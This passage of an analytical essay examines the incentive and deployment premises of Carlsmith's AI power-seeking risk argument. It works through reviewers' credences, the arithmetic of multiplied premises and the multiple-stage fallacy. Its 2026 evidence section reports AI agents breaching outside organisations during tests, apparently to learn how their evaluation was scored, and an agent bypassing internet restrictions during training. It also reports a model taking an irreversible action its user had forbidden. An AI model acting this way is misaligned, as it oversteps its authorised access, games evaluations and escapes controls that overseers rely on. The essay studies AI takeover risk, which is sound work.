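Lifland, also at 90%, thought Carlsmith's approach underrated the problem of many actors. He wanted people to ask how likely the world is to reach a state where nobody will deploy a system that could disempower humanity, rather than the more natural question of whether a single AI system would cause a disaster. Reaching that state might require the leading developers to agree to slow down, or safe AI systems to police the others. Carlsmith agreed that such a state matters and that the report could have emphasised it more.

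The anonymous computer scientist, whose credence in the deployment premise was above 80%, suggested that warnings might come from people misusing AI. A serious attack by criminals could lead to tighter controls before any misaligned system did comparable damage. This possibility supports a lower credence, so other considerations must have outweighed it.

### How three disagreements lead to different numbers

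Nanda's suggestion of treating warning shots separately makes the gap easier to understand. Suppose the deployment premise fails only if people get useful warnings and then respond well enough. Someone who thinks warnings are 70% likely, and a good enough response to them 50% likely, expects people to avoid the damage 35% of the time and so gives the premise 65%. Someone with Kokotajlo's doubts might put these at 40% and 25%, which gives 90%. Getting down to the superforecasters' 25% would require about 87% on both. These inputs are invented, and the estimate changes if the systems might be too limited to do the damage. With a 30% chance of that, about 80% on both would be enough. Even so, a low figure requires a lot of confidence both that warnings will come and that people will act on them.

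The number of developers matters because a warning prevents deployment only if all of them heed it. If each developer again has an independent 5% chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance of at least one release is 64% with twenty developers and about 14% with three. The software engineer's figure makes sense if there are closer to three developers, and Lifland's makes more sense if there are closer to twenty. Even with many developers, however, there could be little harm if the few with the most powerful systems were careful and could contain the rest.

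Testing affects the deployment premise and the premise before it. If five unsafe systems await release and tests catch each one 90% of the time, at least one gets through about 41% of the time, assuming the failures are independent. If the tests catch 99%, that falls to about 5%. Developers who use similar tests may share blind spots, so a disguise that fools one of them may fool them all. And if Soares is right, better tests help less than these figures suggest, because some developers will see the fault and release the system anyway.

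### The evidence from 2026

Today's AI systems may not meet the APS definition, so their failures are only indirect evidence about the deployment premise. The evidence on testing mostly supports the pessimists. The think tank CNAS (2026) warns that a misaligned system can do well in tests because its wrong objective happens to produce the right behaviour there, and the difference may not show until people use the system in the real world. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that the most concerning behaviour appears only in deliberately constructed stress tests. Researchers can't fully explain this behaviour or confidently prevent it. An optimist can fairly reply that the tests did reveal it.

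Agents from at least two developers also gained access to outside systems while they were being tested. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as OpenAI reported in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). These incidents resemble what Carlsmith calls unintentional deployment and support Lifland's complaint that the premises are too narrow.

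The agents' motive also matters, because the deployment premise counts only damage from misaligned power-seeking. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. Breaking into a company for that purpose is clearly something the developers didn't intend, but it isn't obviously an attempt to gain lasting power.

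OpenAI's response is the best evidence for the optimists. It paused training, and Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that it had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI gave up a product launch because of a fault found in testing, which Soares was sceptical a company would do.

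OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer after the Hugging Face attack, but that didn't solve the problem. On 20 September an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), and the company announced a much wider pause. Someone who started with a 70% chance of warnings and a 50% chance of a good response to them might now raise the chance of warnings to 95%, since warnings have plainly arrived. That would lower their figure for the deployment premise from 65% to about 53%. If the repeated failure also led them to lower the chance of a good response to 37%, their figure would return to 65%.

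Whether developers learn the right lesson is also uncertain. *V and V takes on OpenAI's long horizon incidents*, a commentary from the standpoint of verification and validation (checking that a system meets its requirements), discusses an OpenAI model that took an irreversible action its user had explicitly ruled out. OpenAI's published rules for its models already covered the situation, but OpenAI didn't mention them in its public account of the incident. One of the fixes was to train the model to remember instructions. This may fix that fault without solving the wider problem, which was Carlsmith's worry about quick fixes.

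Anthropic's change of policy favours the pessimists, especially on whether the least cautious developer decides the outcome. In February the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. A developer that follows this rule lets its rivals' progress determine how careful it can be, much like the team in the example of the foreign state. The new policy still allows pauses, and in August Anthropic said it had halted some higher-risk training for several weeks. But both companies chose to pause, so their pauses show little about what a less careful developer would do.

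The damage so far is hard to estimate but far below the $1 trillion that the deployment premise requires. Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, The Next Web reported in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open* (September 2026). If the July attack had destroyed the company, the loss would have been about 1.3% of that threshold before adjusting for inflation. The low total so far does little to settle the disagreement, because someone who gave the premise 90% and someone who gave it 25% could both have expected limited damage from AI systems this early, more than 40 years before 2070.

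## How much the overall estimate depends on the two premises

Suppose a reader raises their credence on the incentive premise from 80% to 89% because of the demand for AI agents since 2021, and lowers their credence on the deployment premise from 65% to 53% because of the warnings of 2026. If they keep Carlsmith's other four figures, their chance of catastrophe by 2070 falls from 5.1% to 4.7%. The incentive change alone would raise it to 5.7%, and the deployment change alone would lower it to 4.2%. Although both changes in credence are sizeable, each alone moves the total by less than one percentage point.

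### Changing one credence at a time

The overall estimate is a product, so changing one credence changes it in the same proportion. Without the incentive premise, Carlsmith's other five figures multiply to 6.4%:

0.65 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.064

That is what he would get if he were certain about incentives. His actual 80% gives 5.1%, and Thorstad's 20% would give 1.3%. Leaving out the deployment premise instead gives 7.9%:

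0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.079

With the superforecasters' 25% for deployment, this becomes 2.0%. Certainty about both premises gives 9.9%.

These two premises can lower the estimate much further than they can raise it. Raising the credence in the incentives premise to 100% multiplies the total by only 1.25, and doing the same for the deployment premise multiplies it by about 1.5. A reader like Soares, who thinks 5% is far too low, must therefore disagree with Carlsmith mainly about something else.

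The table below shows what the overall estimate would be if each person's credences on these two premises replaced the original ones and the other four figures stayed the same. It leaves out Soares, who gave no separate figures in his main estimate, and Anonymous 2, who gave only a lower bound for deployment. All figures are percentages.

| Source of the credences | Incentives replaced | Deployment replaced | Both replaced |
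|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, Lifland | 5.8 | 7.1 | 8.0 |
| Wallace | 5.1 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Original report, Aschenbrenner | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Levinstein | 4.2 | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| Garfinkel | 5.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Tarsney | 5.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Nanda | 3.2 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Superforecasters, final medians | 5.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Thorstad | 1.3 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Anonymous 1 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Levinstein gave 65% to the incentives premise and 80% to the deployment premise, the reverse of Carlsmith's figures, so the swap doesn't change the overall estimate.

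The last column ranges from 0.5% to 8.0%, a factor of sixteen, while these reviewers' actual overall estimates differ by a factor of more than three million. Nearly all of that disagreement comes from the other four premises.

The same change in one credence moves the overall estimate by more percentage points when the other credences are high. Raising Nanda's incentive credence from 50% to 80% would raise Nanda's overall estimate from 9.0% to 14.4%. The same change would raise Anonymous 1's from 2.3% to 3.6%. But the estimate from Anonymous 1, the software engineer who expected warning shots to work, depends heavily on the deployment premise. Replacing the engineer's 10% with 65% would raise the estimate from 2.3% to 14.7%, almost three times Carlsmith's.

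### Each premise's share of the reduction

In an appendix, Carlsmith restates the argument as a series of chances that things go well. There is a 35% chance that APS systems won't be feasible by 2070, a 20% chance that there won't be strong incentives to build and deploy them if they are, and so on. Multiplying each chance by the probability that all the earlier premises hold gives the probability that the argument first fails at that premise. This is 0.65 × 0.20, or 13%, for the incentive premise and 0.208 × 0.35, or about 7%, for the deployment premise.

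By this count, doubt about the incentive premise appears to lower the estimate nearly twice as much as doubt about the deployment premise, even though Carlsmith doubts the incentive premise less. This is because the incentive premise comes earlier, when 65% of the probability remains, compared with 20.8% at the deployment premise.

Logarithms get rid of this effect. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of the numbers multiplied, so each premise contributes the same amount wherever it comes in the sequence. One way to picture this is to count halvings. A credence of 50% halves the running total once, 25% halves it twice, and 80% does about a third of a halving. Getting from 100% down to 5.1% takes about 4.3 halvings, and each premise's share of the reduction is its own halvings divided by that total:

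share of a premise = log(its credence) ÷ log(overall estimate)

| Premise | Credence (%) | Points removed, in order | Halvings | Share of the reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible by 2070 | 65 | 35.0 | 0.62 | 14.5 |
| Incentives | 80 | 13.0 | 0.32 | 7.5 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40 | 31.2 | 1.32 | 30.9 |
| Deployment | 65 | 7.3 | 0.62 | 14.5 |
| Disempowerment | 40 | 8.1 | 1.32 | 30.9 |
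| Catastrophe | 95 | 0.3 | 0.07 | 1.7 |

Incentives and deployment together account for about 22% of the reduction. Alignment difficulty and disempowerment account for about 62%, so Carlsmith's estimate is low mostly because he thinks safe systems may not be so hard to build and people may recover from serious failures.

A premise's share measures how much of the reduction in the overall estimate comes from doubt about that premise. A premise with a small share can still be essential to the argument. If Carlsmith had been certain of the incentive premise, its share would be zero, but the argument would still fail if the premise turned out to be false. The shares also differ from person to person. For the superforecasters' final medians, incentives account for 1.7% of the reduction, deployment for 22.5% and disempowerment for 48.5%. For Anonymous 1, deployment accounts for about 61%.

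### Where the estimates separate

The running product shows how much probability is left after each premise. All figures are percentages.

| | Feasible | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Deployment | Disempowerment | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original report | 65 | 52 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Superforecasters, final medians | 80 | 72 | 41.8 | 10.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 44 | 22 | 8.8 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
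| Thorstad | 75 | 15 | 0.015 | 0.0045 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |

The superforecasters' combined probability for the first three premises is twice Carlsmith's. Including the deployment premise brings their estimate below his, because they assign it 25% and he assigns it 65%.

The product of the superforecasters' medians is about 25 times smaller than Carlsmith's total. The first four premises together account for a factor of only 1.3, and the last two for a factor of 19. If the superforecasters accepted his 65% for deployment, their product would rise from 0.2% to 0.5%. If they accepted his 40% for disempowerment instead, it would rise to 1.7%.

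Tarsney's cumulative estimate is slightly above Carlsmith's after three premises, but well below it after deployment and still below it at the end. His 40% on deployment accounts for the whole gap. If he had assigned deployment 65% and kept his other figures, his total would be 5.7%, slightly more than Carlsmith's.

Thorstad's 20% on incentives is the most unusual estimate for that premise, but it does little to explain why his total is so small. If he accepted Carlsmith's figures for both incentives and deployment, his total would rise about ninefold, to 0.0002%. If he kept his own figures on those premises and accepted Carlsmith's 40% each for alignment difficulty and disempowerment, it would rise 32,000-fold, to 0.7%.

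### Incentives also affect how tempting unsafe systems are

These calculations change one credence and hold the others still, but a person's reasons for changing one may also be reasons to change another. Carlsmith's shorter version of the argument gives some idea of how large this effect is. It has three premises:

0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 ≈ 0.046

The shorter version gives 65% for feasibility, 35% for alignment difficulty, and 20% for the chance that misaligned systems then disempower people on a catastrophic scale. The figure for alignment difficulty is down from 40% because the shorter version doesn't assume strong incentives, so fewer unsafe systems would look worth releasing.

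If the 35% is an average over worlds with and without strong incentives, it implies a figure for the worlds without them:

0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × *x* = 0.35, so *x* = 0.15

Carlsmith never gives this 15% figure; it is an inference, and a shaky one because he seems to round his credences to the nearest five points. Even if the 40% is exact, the 35% could be anything from 32.5% to 37.5%, so *x* could be anything from 2.5% to 27.5%. All of these values are well below 40%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

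The totals show signs of rounding too. Any future that satisfies all six premises also satisfies the three premises of the shorter argument, so its probability can't be lower. But the shorter argument comes to 4.6% and the longer one to 5.1%. With everything else unchanged, the shorter argument's 20% would have to be at least 22.6% to make the totals consistent. Carlsmith reports both totals as about 5%, and they aren't reliable to any greater precision.

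The 15% also suggests that some risk remains when the incentive premise is false. If Carlsmith's later figures stay the same in those cases, catastrophes without strong incentives would add about 0.5 percentage points to his 5.1%, for a total of 5.6%. With Thorstad's 20% on incentives, the six-premise product is only 1.3%, but catastrophes without strong incentives add 1.9 points, for a total of 3.2%. Lowering the incentive credence from 80% to 20% removes about 43% of the total risk, compared with 75% of the six-premise product.

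That calculation probably overstates the remaining risk. Carlsmith bases his 65% credence in the deployment premise partly on the incentives at stake, so he would presumably lower it if those incentives were weak.

Incentives can also be stronger than the premise requires. Suppose a reader decides that demand for capable agents is enormous and raises the incentive credence to 95%. That change alone raises the total from 5.1% to 6.1%. But enormous demand would also make developers more willing to release systems they have doubts about. If the reader therefore raises alignment difficulty to 50% and deployment to 70%, the total is 8.2%. In this example, the indirect effect is about twice as large as the direct one.

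### Changing alignment difficulty and deployment together

Deployment and alignment difficulty are also hard to separate. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* describes an interactive model built from Carlsmith's premises, and its accompanying notes record a workshop where participants tried to estimate them. The participants took the alignment-difficulty premise to mean that at least one APS system is misaligned, and that any given deployed system has a reasonable chance of being misaligned. Under this interpretation, careful developers could have safe systems while reckless competitors don't.

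Anyone estimating the deployment premise has to average over very different worlds. In some, people already use safe APS systems for defence, and in others smaller failures have led to a strong response. In still others, a misaligned system improves too fast for anyone to react, or change is slow but every system is misaligned. An estimate of 65% could come from many combinations of these. Several participants wanted to split the alignment-difficulty premise into one question about how likely people are to build misaligned systems and another about how hard it is to build aligned ones.

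Because of this overlap, replacing Carlsmith's deployment credence with someone else's can mislead unless the alignment-difficulty credence it depends on is replaced too. Wallace's 95% on deployment raises Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 7.5%, but adding Wallace's 30% on alignment difficulty lowers it to 5.6%. The superforecasters' 25% on deployment lowers the total to 2.0%, but adding their 58% on alignment difficulty raises it to 2.9%. Kokotajlo and Lifland are more pessimistic than Carlsmith on both premises, so adding their second figure moves the total further from his. Their deployment figure alone gives 7.1%, and both figures together give 13.3%.

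The workshop participants also found that $1 trillion of damage was an unnatural intermediate step in some of the takeovers they imagined. A system might gain resources legally after people had delegated a lot of power to it, or take over quietly through manipulation and economic pressure. A reader who expects this kind of takeover might give the deployment premise a low credence because little would be visibly damaged. That would lower their overall estimate, although they were no less worried about losing control. The participants also weren't sure whether spending on defence should count towards the $1 trillion.

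### Varying all the premises at once

Carlsmith doesn't list the low and high inputs behind his range of about 1% to about 40%, but the totals show roughly how far those inputs must be from his own six credences. His six have the same product as six credences of about 61% each. Six equal credences would each have to be about 46% to multiply to 1%, and about 86% to multiply to 40%.

Different credences on incentives and deployment could account for the low end of this range but not the high end. With the other four figures fixed, a credence of about 32% on each of these two premises would bring the total down to 1%. Certainty about both would raise it only to 9.9%, so any total near 40% requires much higher credences on the remaining premises.

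Carlsmith also tried a rough model that drew values at random from the high and low ranges. This narrowed the range of totals a bit, since all six draws are unlikely to be extreme in the same direction. He warned that the model missed some correlations between premises. A person who is pessimistic about one premise may well be pessimistic about the others, which makes extreme totals more common than they would be if the draws were independent.

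Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, took this kind of simulation further. Bates, whose background is in health economics, surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, of whom 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert. The survey adapted Carlsmith's premises for an essay contest run by the Future Fund. It assumed that AGI would be invented, set no 2070 deadline, and added a step to exclude catastrophes that people caused deliberately by using AI. The average answers were:

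- 97.2% for strong incentives to build AGI systems and use them for real-world tasks
- 72.8% for alignment difficulty
- 62.5% for AGI not being deliberately given a catastrophic task
- 85.1% for AGI being exposed to "high-impact" inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage
- 57.0% for this growing into permanent disempowerment
- 87.2% for that being an existential catastrophe

These multiply to 18.7%, close to the 23.2% that respondents gave when the survey asked for the overall risk directly. Bates then built 5,000 artificial forecasts, each made by picking one respondent's answer at random for each premise and multiplying the picks. The risk was below 3% in just over half of these forecasts and 50% or more in about 5% of them. Bates summarised them with their geometric mean, about 1.6%, which is less than a tenth of the 18.7%.

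The result is low partly because one very low credence makes the whole product tiny. Higher credences on the other premises can't offset it, since none can exceed 100%. If four premises get 60% and another gets 10%, the product is already down to about 1.3%.

But the 1.6% isn't a good estimate of the chance of catastrophe, because a geometric mean gives very low values a lot of influence. Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities, one with a 1% risk and one with a 30% risk. The chance of catastrophe is 15.5%, but the geometric mean is about 5.5%. There is a case for geometric averaging for pooling several forecasts of the same event, but Bates treats the runs as different worlds we might be living in. The chance of catastrophe is then the ordinary mean of the runs, which was about 9.6%, six times the headline figure.

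Picking each answer separately also creates artificial forecasts that may not match anyone's views, such as one that combines an optimist's answer on alignment with a pessimist's on disempowerment. Multiplying each respondent's own answers instead gives an ordinary mean of about 17.3% and a geometric mean of about 2.3%. The ordinary mean is much higher this way, which suggests that some respondents were consistently pessimistic and that mixing their answers with other people's hid this.

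Bates also ran the method on the unaltered figures from Carlsmith and ten of his reviewers, and low-risk results were again much more common than high-risk ones. Thorstad's and Anonymous 2's answers help explain why. If the simulation used every figure those reviewers gave, about 29% of its runs would include Thorstad's 0.1% on alignment difficulty or one of the two credences below 1% on disempowerment, any of which is enough to make the total negligible. The lowest figures it could draw for the other two premises were Thorstad's 20% for incentives and Anonymous 1's 10% for deployment, each of which lowers the total a lot, but not by a factor of hundreds.

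The simulation of the survey answers gives another reason to think that the incentive premise matters less. Bates compared the answers used in runs with a risk below 3% with those used in runs above 35%. The two sets were almost the same on incentives, so a person's credence in that premise does little to predict whether their overall risk estimate is high or low. The two sets differed more on alignment difficulty. The most informative questions were whether people would deliberately give AI a catastrophic task and whether a misaligned system could grow powerful enough to disempower everyone.

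Some of this may come from the wording. The survey asked about AGI, while Carlsmith asks about APS systems, so respondents didn't have to judge whether useful systems would need strategic awareness. Nearly all of them were close to certain about incentives, so their answers could not differ much. On high-impact inputs, the survey asked only whether AGI would gain the power to do a lot of damage, whereas the deployment premise requires it to seek power and do the damage. The 85.1% therefore applies to a weaker claim than the one to which Carlsmith gave 65%.

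## Whether multiplying premise credences understates the risk

Multiplying the six credences gives the right total only if each one is right conditional on the earlier premises. Many people who worry about AI think this method reliably gives totals that are too low. They call the error the multiple-stage fallacy, a name Carlsmith takes from Yudkowsky.

Critics who say that multiplying premise credences commits the "multiple-stage fallacy" make three claims. People don't update fully on the earlier premises when they estimate the later ones. They avoid credences near 100%, so every extra premise lowers the total. And a catastrophe can happen even if one of the premises is false, so the product leaves out some of the risk. Carlsmith lists all three in his closing chapter and says the third applies to his own argument. Better credences would fix the first two problems but not the third.

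### Updating on the earlier premises

Strong incentives and dangerous deployment probably go together, because companies take more risks when they have more to gain. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures in which APS systems are feasible, and ignore the alignment-difficulty premise for simplicity. Incentives are strong in 80 of these futures, and dangerous deployment happens in 52 of those 80, or 65%. Incentives are weak in the other 20, and dangerous deployment happens in only 3 of them. That makes 55 in all.

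Multiplying 80% by 55% ignores the correlation between the premises and gives 44% for both together. The correct figure is 52%, which is 80% times 65%, the credence in dangerous deployment *given* strong incentives. Conditional credences already include the correlation, so adding a further allowance for it counts it twice. However, people asked for the conditional credence may give a figure closer to 55% than to 65%.

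For the incentive premise, this mistake can have only a small effect, because a person who already thinks strong incentives are 80% likely learns little by assuming them. Even if dangerous deployment never happened without strong incentives, the 55 futures would all fall among the 80, and the conditional credence would be 69%. In general, failing to update on a premise with a credence of 80% makes the total too low by a factor of at most 1 ÷ 0.80, or 1.25. If Carlsmith ignored the incentive premise entirely when he estimated the later ones, correcting the mistake would raise his 5.1% to at most 6.4%.

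The alignment-difficulty premise leaves more room for error than the incentive premise. Carlsmith gave it only 40%, so a reader who doesn't assume it when estimating the deployment premise could make the total too low by a factor of up to 2.5. Failing to imagine a world full of unsafe systems that are tempting to deploy is therefore a more likely reason for a low deployment credence than failing to imagine strong incentives.

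Carlsmith suspected he had made a mistake of this kind at a later step. Soares expected few systems to stop at a trillion dollars of damage. In reply, Carlsmith said he had been thinking about revising his credence on disempowerment to reflect a closer connection between damage on that scale and disempowerment. Raising that credence from 40% to 60%, for example, would take his total from 5.1% to 7.7%.

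Soares also thinks that if the first few predictions on a list come true, people should trust the rest more, because whatever produced the list is probably more reliable than they had assumed. He thinks the statistician Nate Silver missed this when he estimated the chance that Donald Trump would win the Republican nomination by multiplying Trump's chances of getting through each of a series of stages.

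The reviewers' own figures show how this could work for incentives and deployment. Ten reviewers gave exact credences for both in their main estimates. A reader who has no idea which of them is right might average their credences, which gives 68.5% on incentives and 61.3% on deployment, and multiply the averages to get 42%. Multiplying each reviewer's two figures first and then averaging the results gives a modestly higher answer, about 46%, because the reviewers who expect strong incentives also tend to expect harmful deployment. Learning that incentives are strong should make this reader trust Kokotajlo and Lifland more and Thorstad less, which raises the deployment figure from 61% to about 67%.

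Carlsmith agreed with Soares on the principle. He proposed finding whatever drives the correlation and making it a premise. For example, if Trump's chances depended mostly on whether he was a very effective campaigner, a forecaster should estimate the probability of that directly. For AI, Carlsmith suggested that the driver might be a very fast increase in capabilities, general incompetence in society's response, or Yudkowsky being right about most things. He saw little connection between how hard alignment is and either when AI arrives or how well society responds. He thought the most likely link between those questions was that the same people might be right about all of them.

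### Reluctance to give credences near 100%

A person who wants to seem reasonably uncertain may give every premise a probability near 50%. Soares pointed out that with *n* premises this pushes the overall probability towards 1 in 2^*n*. Six premises give 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, and three give 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these, close to their geometric mean of about 4.4%. Soares worried that Carlsmith's numbers mostly came from this effect.

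The match is suggestive but weak evidence. Many totals would fall between 1.6% and 12.5%, and Carlsmith's credences range from 40% to 95%.

Soares found the effect in his own numbers. He had reached 77% using the three-premise version and guessed that the six-premise version would give less. His quick figures of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100% multiply to about 69%. Part of the drop comes from the deployment premise. In the short version, he gave 95% to everything after alignment difficulty, but in the long version he gave 95% to deployment and another 95% to disempowerment, which multiply to about 90%. To keep his original 95%, he would have needed about 97.5% on each, but he was choosing numbers in steps of five.

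This bias could affect someone who is nearly certain of the incentives premise but says 90% out of caution. If their real credence is 98%, their total should be about 9% higher than they report, for example 5.4% instead of 5%. The bias is a poor explanation for Carlsmith's 65% on deployment, because 65% is far from 100% and he gives specific reasons for it, such as warning shots.

But the deployment premise is easy to divide, and the number of parts could affect the final probability. Someone might require that a developer releases an unsafe system, that the system gets an opportunity to seize power, and that nobody stops it in time. Three conditions at 87% each multiply to about 66%. Someone who never goes above 80% would get at most 51% from the same three.

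Avoiding extreme credences can also make the total too high when a person thinks one step is nearly impossible. Lowering a credence from 99% to 90% cuts the total by 9%, but raising one from 1% to 10% multiplies it by ten. Thorstad gave alignment difficulty 0.1%. Had he said 5% out of modesty, his overall estimate would have been 50 times higher.

### Catastrophes that don't satisfy every premise

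The product of the six credences is the probability of a catastrophe in which all six premises are true. The total probability of a power-seeking catastrophe by 2070 is that product plus the probability of a catastrophe in which at least one premise is false. The second term can't be negative, so Carlsmith calls his estimate a lower bound. If the six credences are too high, however, the true risk could be below the product.

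Carlsmith notes that someone might build and deploy a misaligned APS system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. In that case the incentive premise is false, and the product of the credences leaves out any catastrophe that follows. His other examples are systems that get out even though nobody finds them attractive to release, and systems that seek power without meeting the APS definition.

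Unintentional deployment mostly bypasses the alignment-difficulty premise, because that premise requires the unsafe systems to be superficially attractive. A system deployed this way can still cause a trillion dollars of damage, as the deployment premise describes. The product of the credences omits the resulting catastrophe when the alignment-difficulty premise fails. A quiet takeover that did little visible damage would be a more direct exception to the deployment premise.

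Carlsmith would add only a percentage point or two to his 5.1% for all these cases, which would make them about 16% to 28% of the total risk. In his replies to Soares, he said that almost any story of a power-seeking catastrophe includes a trillion dollars of damage, and that all the mainstream stories include strong incentives and a hard alignment problem. He didn't think the exceptions made up close to half of the risk. Even if they did, his 5.1% would rise only to about 10%.

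Besides unintentional deployment, Soares allowed for strange events that break some clause of Carlsmith's conditions in ways nobody has thought of. Their probability is hard to estimate, but they are a good reason not to treat a list of known exceptions as complete.

### Many routes to catastrophe

Soares thinks people should use disjunctions, in which any one of several events is enough, more often alongside conjunctions, in which all must happen. If there are many routes to disaster, blocking one doesn't help much. On this view, doubts about commercial demand lower the risk less than Carlsmith's incentive premise implies, because a government might still build the systems for prestige, or a researcher out of curiosity.

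The same credence in the deployment premise can seem surprisingly high to a reader who thinks of separate routes to damage, and surprisingly low to one who thinks of conditions that must all be met. Suppose a company might release a system recklessly, a system might escape during testing, or a thief might deploy a stolen copy. If each has an independent 30% chance of leading to a trillion dollars of damage, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Three necessary conditions at 87% each also give about 66%.

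Carlsmith had added a version of his argument that estimates the chances of things going well, to counter the feeling that scepticism about any claim is more virtuous. Soares didn't think this dealt with the fallacy. In that version, people are safe if any one of six things goes right, so moderate credences push the chance of survival towards 63 in 64. Soares wanted Carlsmith to try an argument in which survival needs several things at once. In his example, people need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a research culture that takes alignment seriously. Credences of 50%, 75% and 60%, which Soares said weren't his own, would give survival a 22.5% chance.

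Carlsmith found the example helpful but replied that people might survive without all three conditions. A research community that wasn't very competent, for instance, might still solve an easy problem. If people had a 30% chance of surviving when at least one condition failed, their overall chance would rise from 22.5% to about 46%. Treating the product of the probabilities as the chance of survival is the same mistake that critics find in the six-premise argument, since the conclusion can be true when one of the conditions is false. The mistake understates the risk in an argument for catastrophe and overstates it in an argument for survival.

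Carlsmith thinks some claims do require several things to happen, such as the prediction that a person will win the lottery and then, by New Year's Day, get hit by lightning while a shark is eating them. People shouldn't estimate the probability of that in one step just because multiplying gives a small number. He thinks people have to judge how many separate conditions an argument has, and that three is close to the minimum for AI catastrophe: advanced AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it and lose everything.

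Merging premises can also hide conditions that have to hold. Someone who asks only whether AI will take over by 2070 may judge by how vivid the story is, without considering whether anyone would build the system, release it and fail to stop it. Keeping incentives and deployment separate makes readers think about each. Carlsmith adds that finding a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better.

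### Reaching a safe state

Lifland had a related objection. He thought people should approach AI as players often approach strategy board games, by aiming for a position from which they are likely to win. The best such position would be one where aligned systems are in use and there is almost no chance that anyone will build a misaligned one that causes a catastrophe. Carlsmith's premises are instead about whether a catastrophe will happen. Logically, a reader could get the same answer either way, but Lifland thought Carlsmith's framing made it easy to undercount the developers who would have to behave well. Counting them all might justify very high credences, but those would feel overconfident.

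Time adds to this problem. Suppose there is a 3% chance each year that somebody's misaligned system does a trillion dollars of damage. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. If people reached a safe state that ended the risk after ten years, the chance would be about 26%. A reader who pictures a single dangerous release may think mostly about the 3%.

In Lifland's framing, the question for the incentive premise is how long strong incentives to build APS systems will last, rather than whether they will exist, because a safe state has to survive them. One company losing interest, or one slow year for the industry, does little good if others still want to build these systems. A low credence in the deployment premise likewise requires something that keeps working, such as an enforceable agreement, rather than a single developer's good decision.

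Carlsmith replied that asking about a good final state would be too broad, because it would bring in people misusing aligned AI, mediocre futures, and dangers that have nothing to do with AI. Lifland answered that even someone concerned only with obvious catastrophes needs to know which states are stable enough to prevent them. This narrower version of his objection holds despite Carlsmith's reply. Readers can use it to check whether they have counted all the developers and all the years, though it doesn't show that 65% is too low.

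### How much the three-premise version proves

Carlsmith wrote his appendix partly to check whether the number of premises affected his answer. Both versions of the argument give about 5%, so at first sight the number of premises makes little difference.

But he chose both sets of numbers and tried to keep them consistent. He had also got used to thinking in terms of the six premises and doubted that the appendix did much to remove bias. If he underestimated the risk in the long version, he could easily have made the same mistake in the short one. The agreement shows that his credences are roughly coherent, but it is very little evidence that they are right.

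A stronger test would give the short version to people who had never seen the long one, give the long version to a similar group, and compare the totals. Soares's two attempts don't meet that standard either, because he made both himself and expected the longer version to give a lower number.

### Direct estimates and forecasting evidence

In an extra question, Good Judgment described to the superforecasters the worry that multiplying credences in many premises biases people towards low numbers. It then asked each forecaster whether the product of their credences differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly to a catastrophe in which all six premises were true, and if so, in which direction.

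Carlsmith's summary of the results doesn't tally the answers, but the overall estimates give some indication of them. At least two forecasters gave overall estimates dozens or hundreds of times higher than the product of their premise credences. For these two, the choice of method mattered far more than any plausible change to their credences on incentives or deployment.

The question was a limited test. Forecasters could tell from its wording which direction of error to expect, which may have encouraged some of them to report an error in that direction. They had also just worked through the premises, so their direct estimates weren't independent of the product of their premise credences. And because the question covered only catastrophes in which all six premises hold, it couldn't measure the risk from curiosity, unintentional deployment or anything else outside those premises.

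Kokotajlo and, on average, the respondents in Bates's survey also gave higher estimates when they judged the total risk directly than when their premise credences were multiplied, though by much smaller factors than those two superforecasters. These differences don't show whether the direct estimate or the product is more accurate.

To find that out, someone has to compare the two methods on questions whose answers are known. niplav (2024), a pseudonymous writer, found little relevant research. Some earlier studies had found that forecasters did better when they broke a problem into parts, but mostly on tasks like separating a sales trend from seasonal changes, which is quite different from multiplying the probabilities of a chain of events. Goodwin and Wright (1993) also warned that breaking a judgment up can reduce accuracy when the parts are more complex or less familiar than the whole.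 Carlsmith's deployment premise may be such a case, since few people have experience judging how a world full of tempting, unsafe AI agents would behave.

niplav then ran a small test with GPT-4 on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had resolved by the time of the test. In one version the model gave a probability directly. In the other it listed the conditions for a "yes", gave each a conditional probability and multiplied them. niplav had been 75% confident that the direct estimates would win, but the multiplied ones did better, with a log score of −0.206 against −0.439, where closer to zero is better. If niplav used natural logarithms, that is like giving the correct answer a probability of about 81% on average, compared with 64%.

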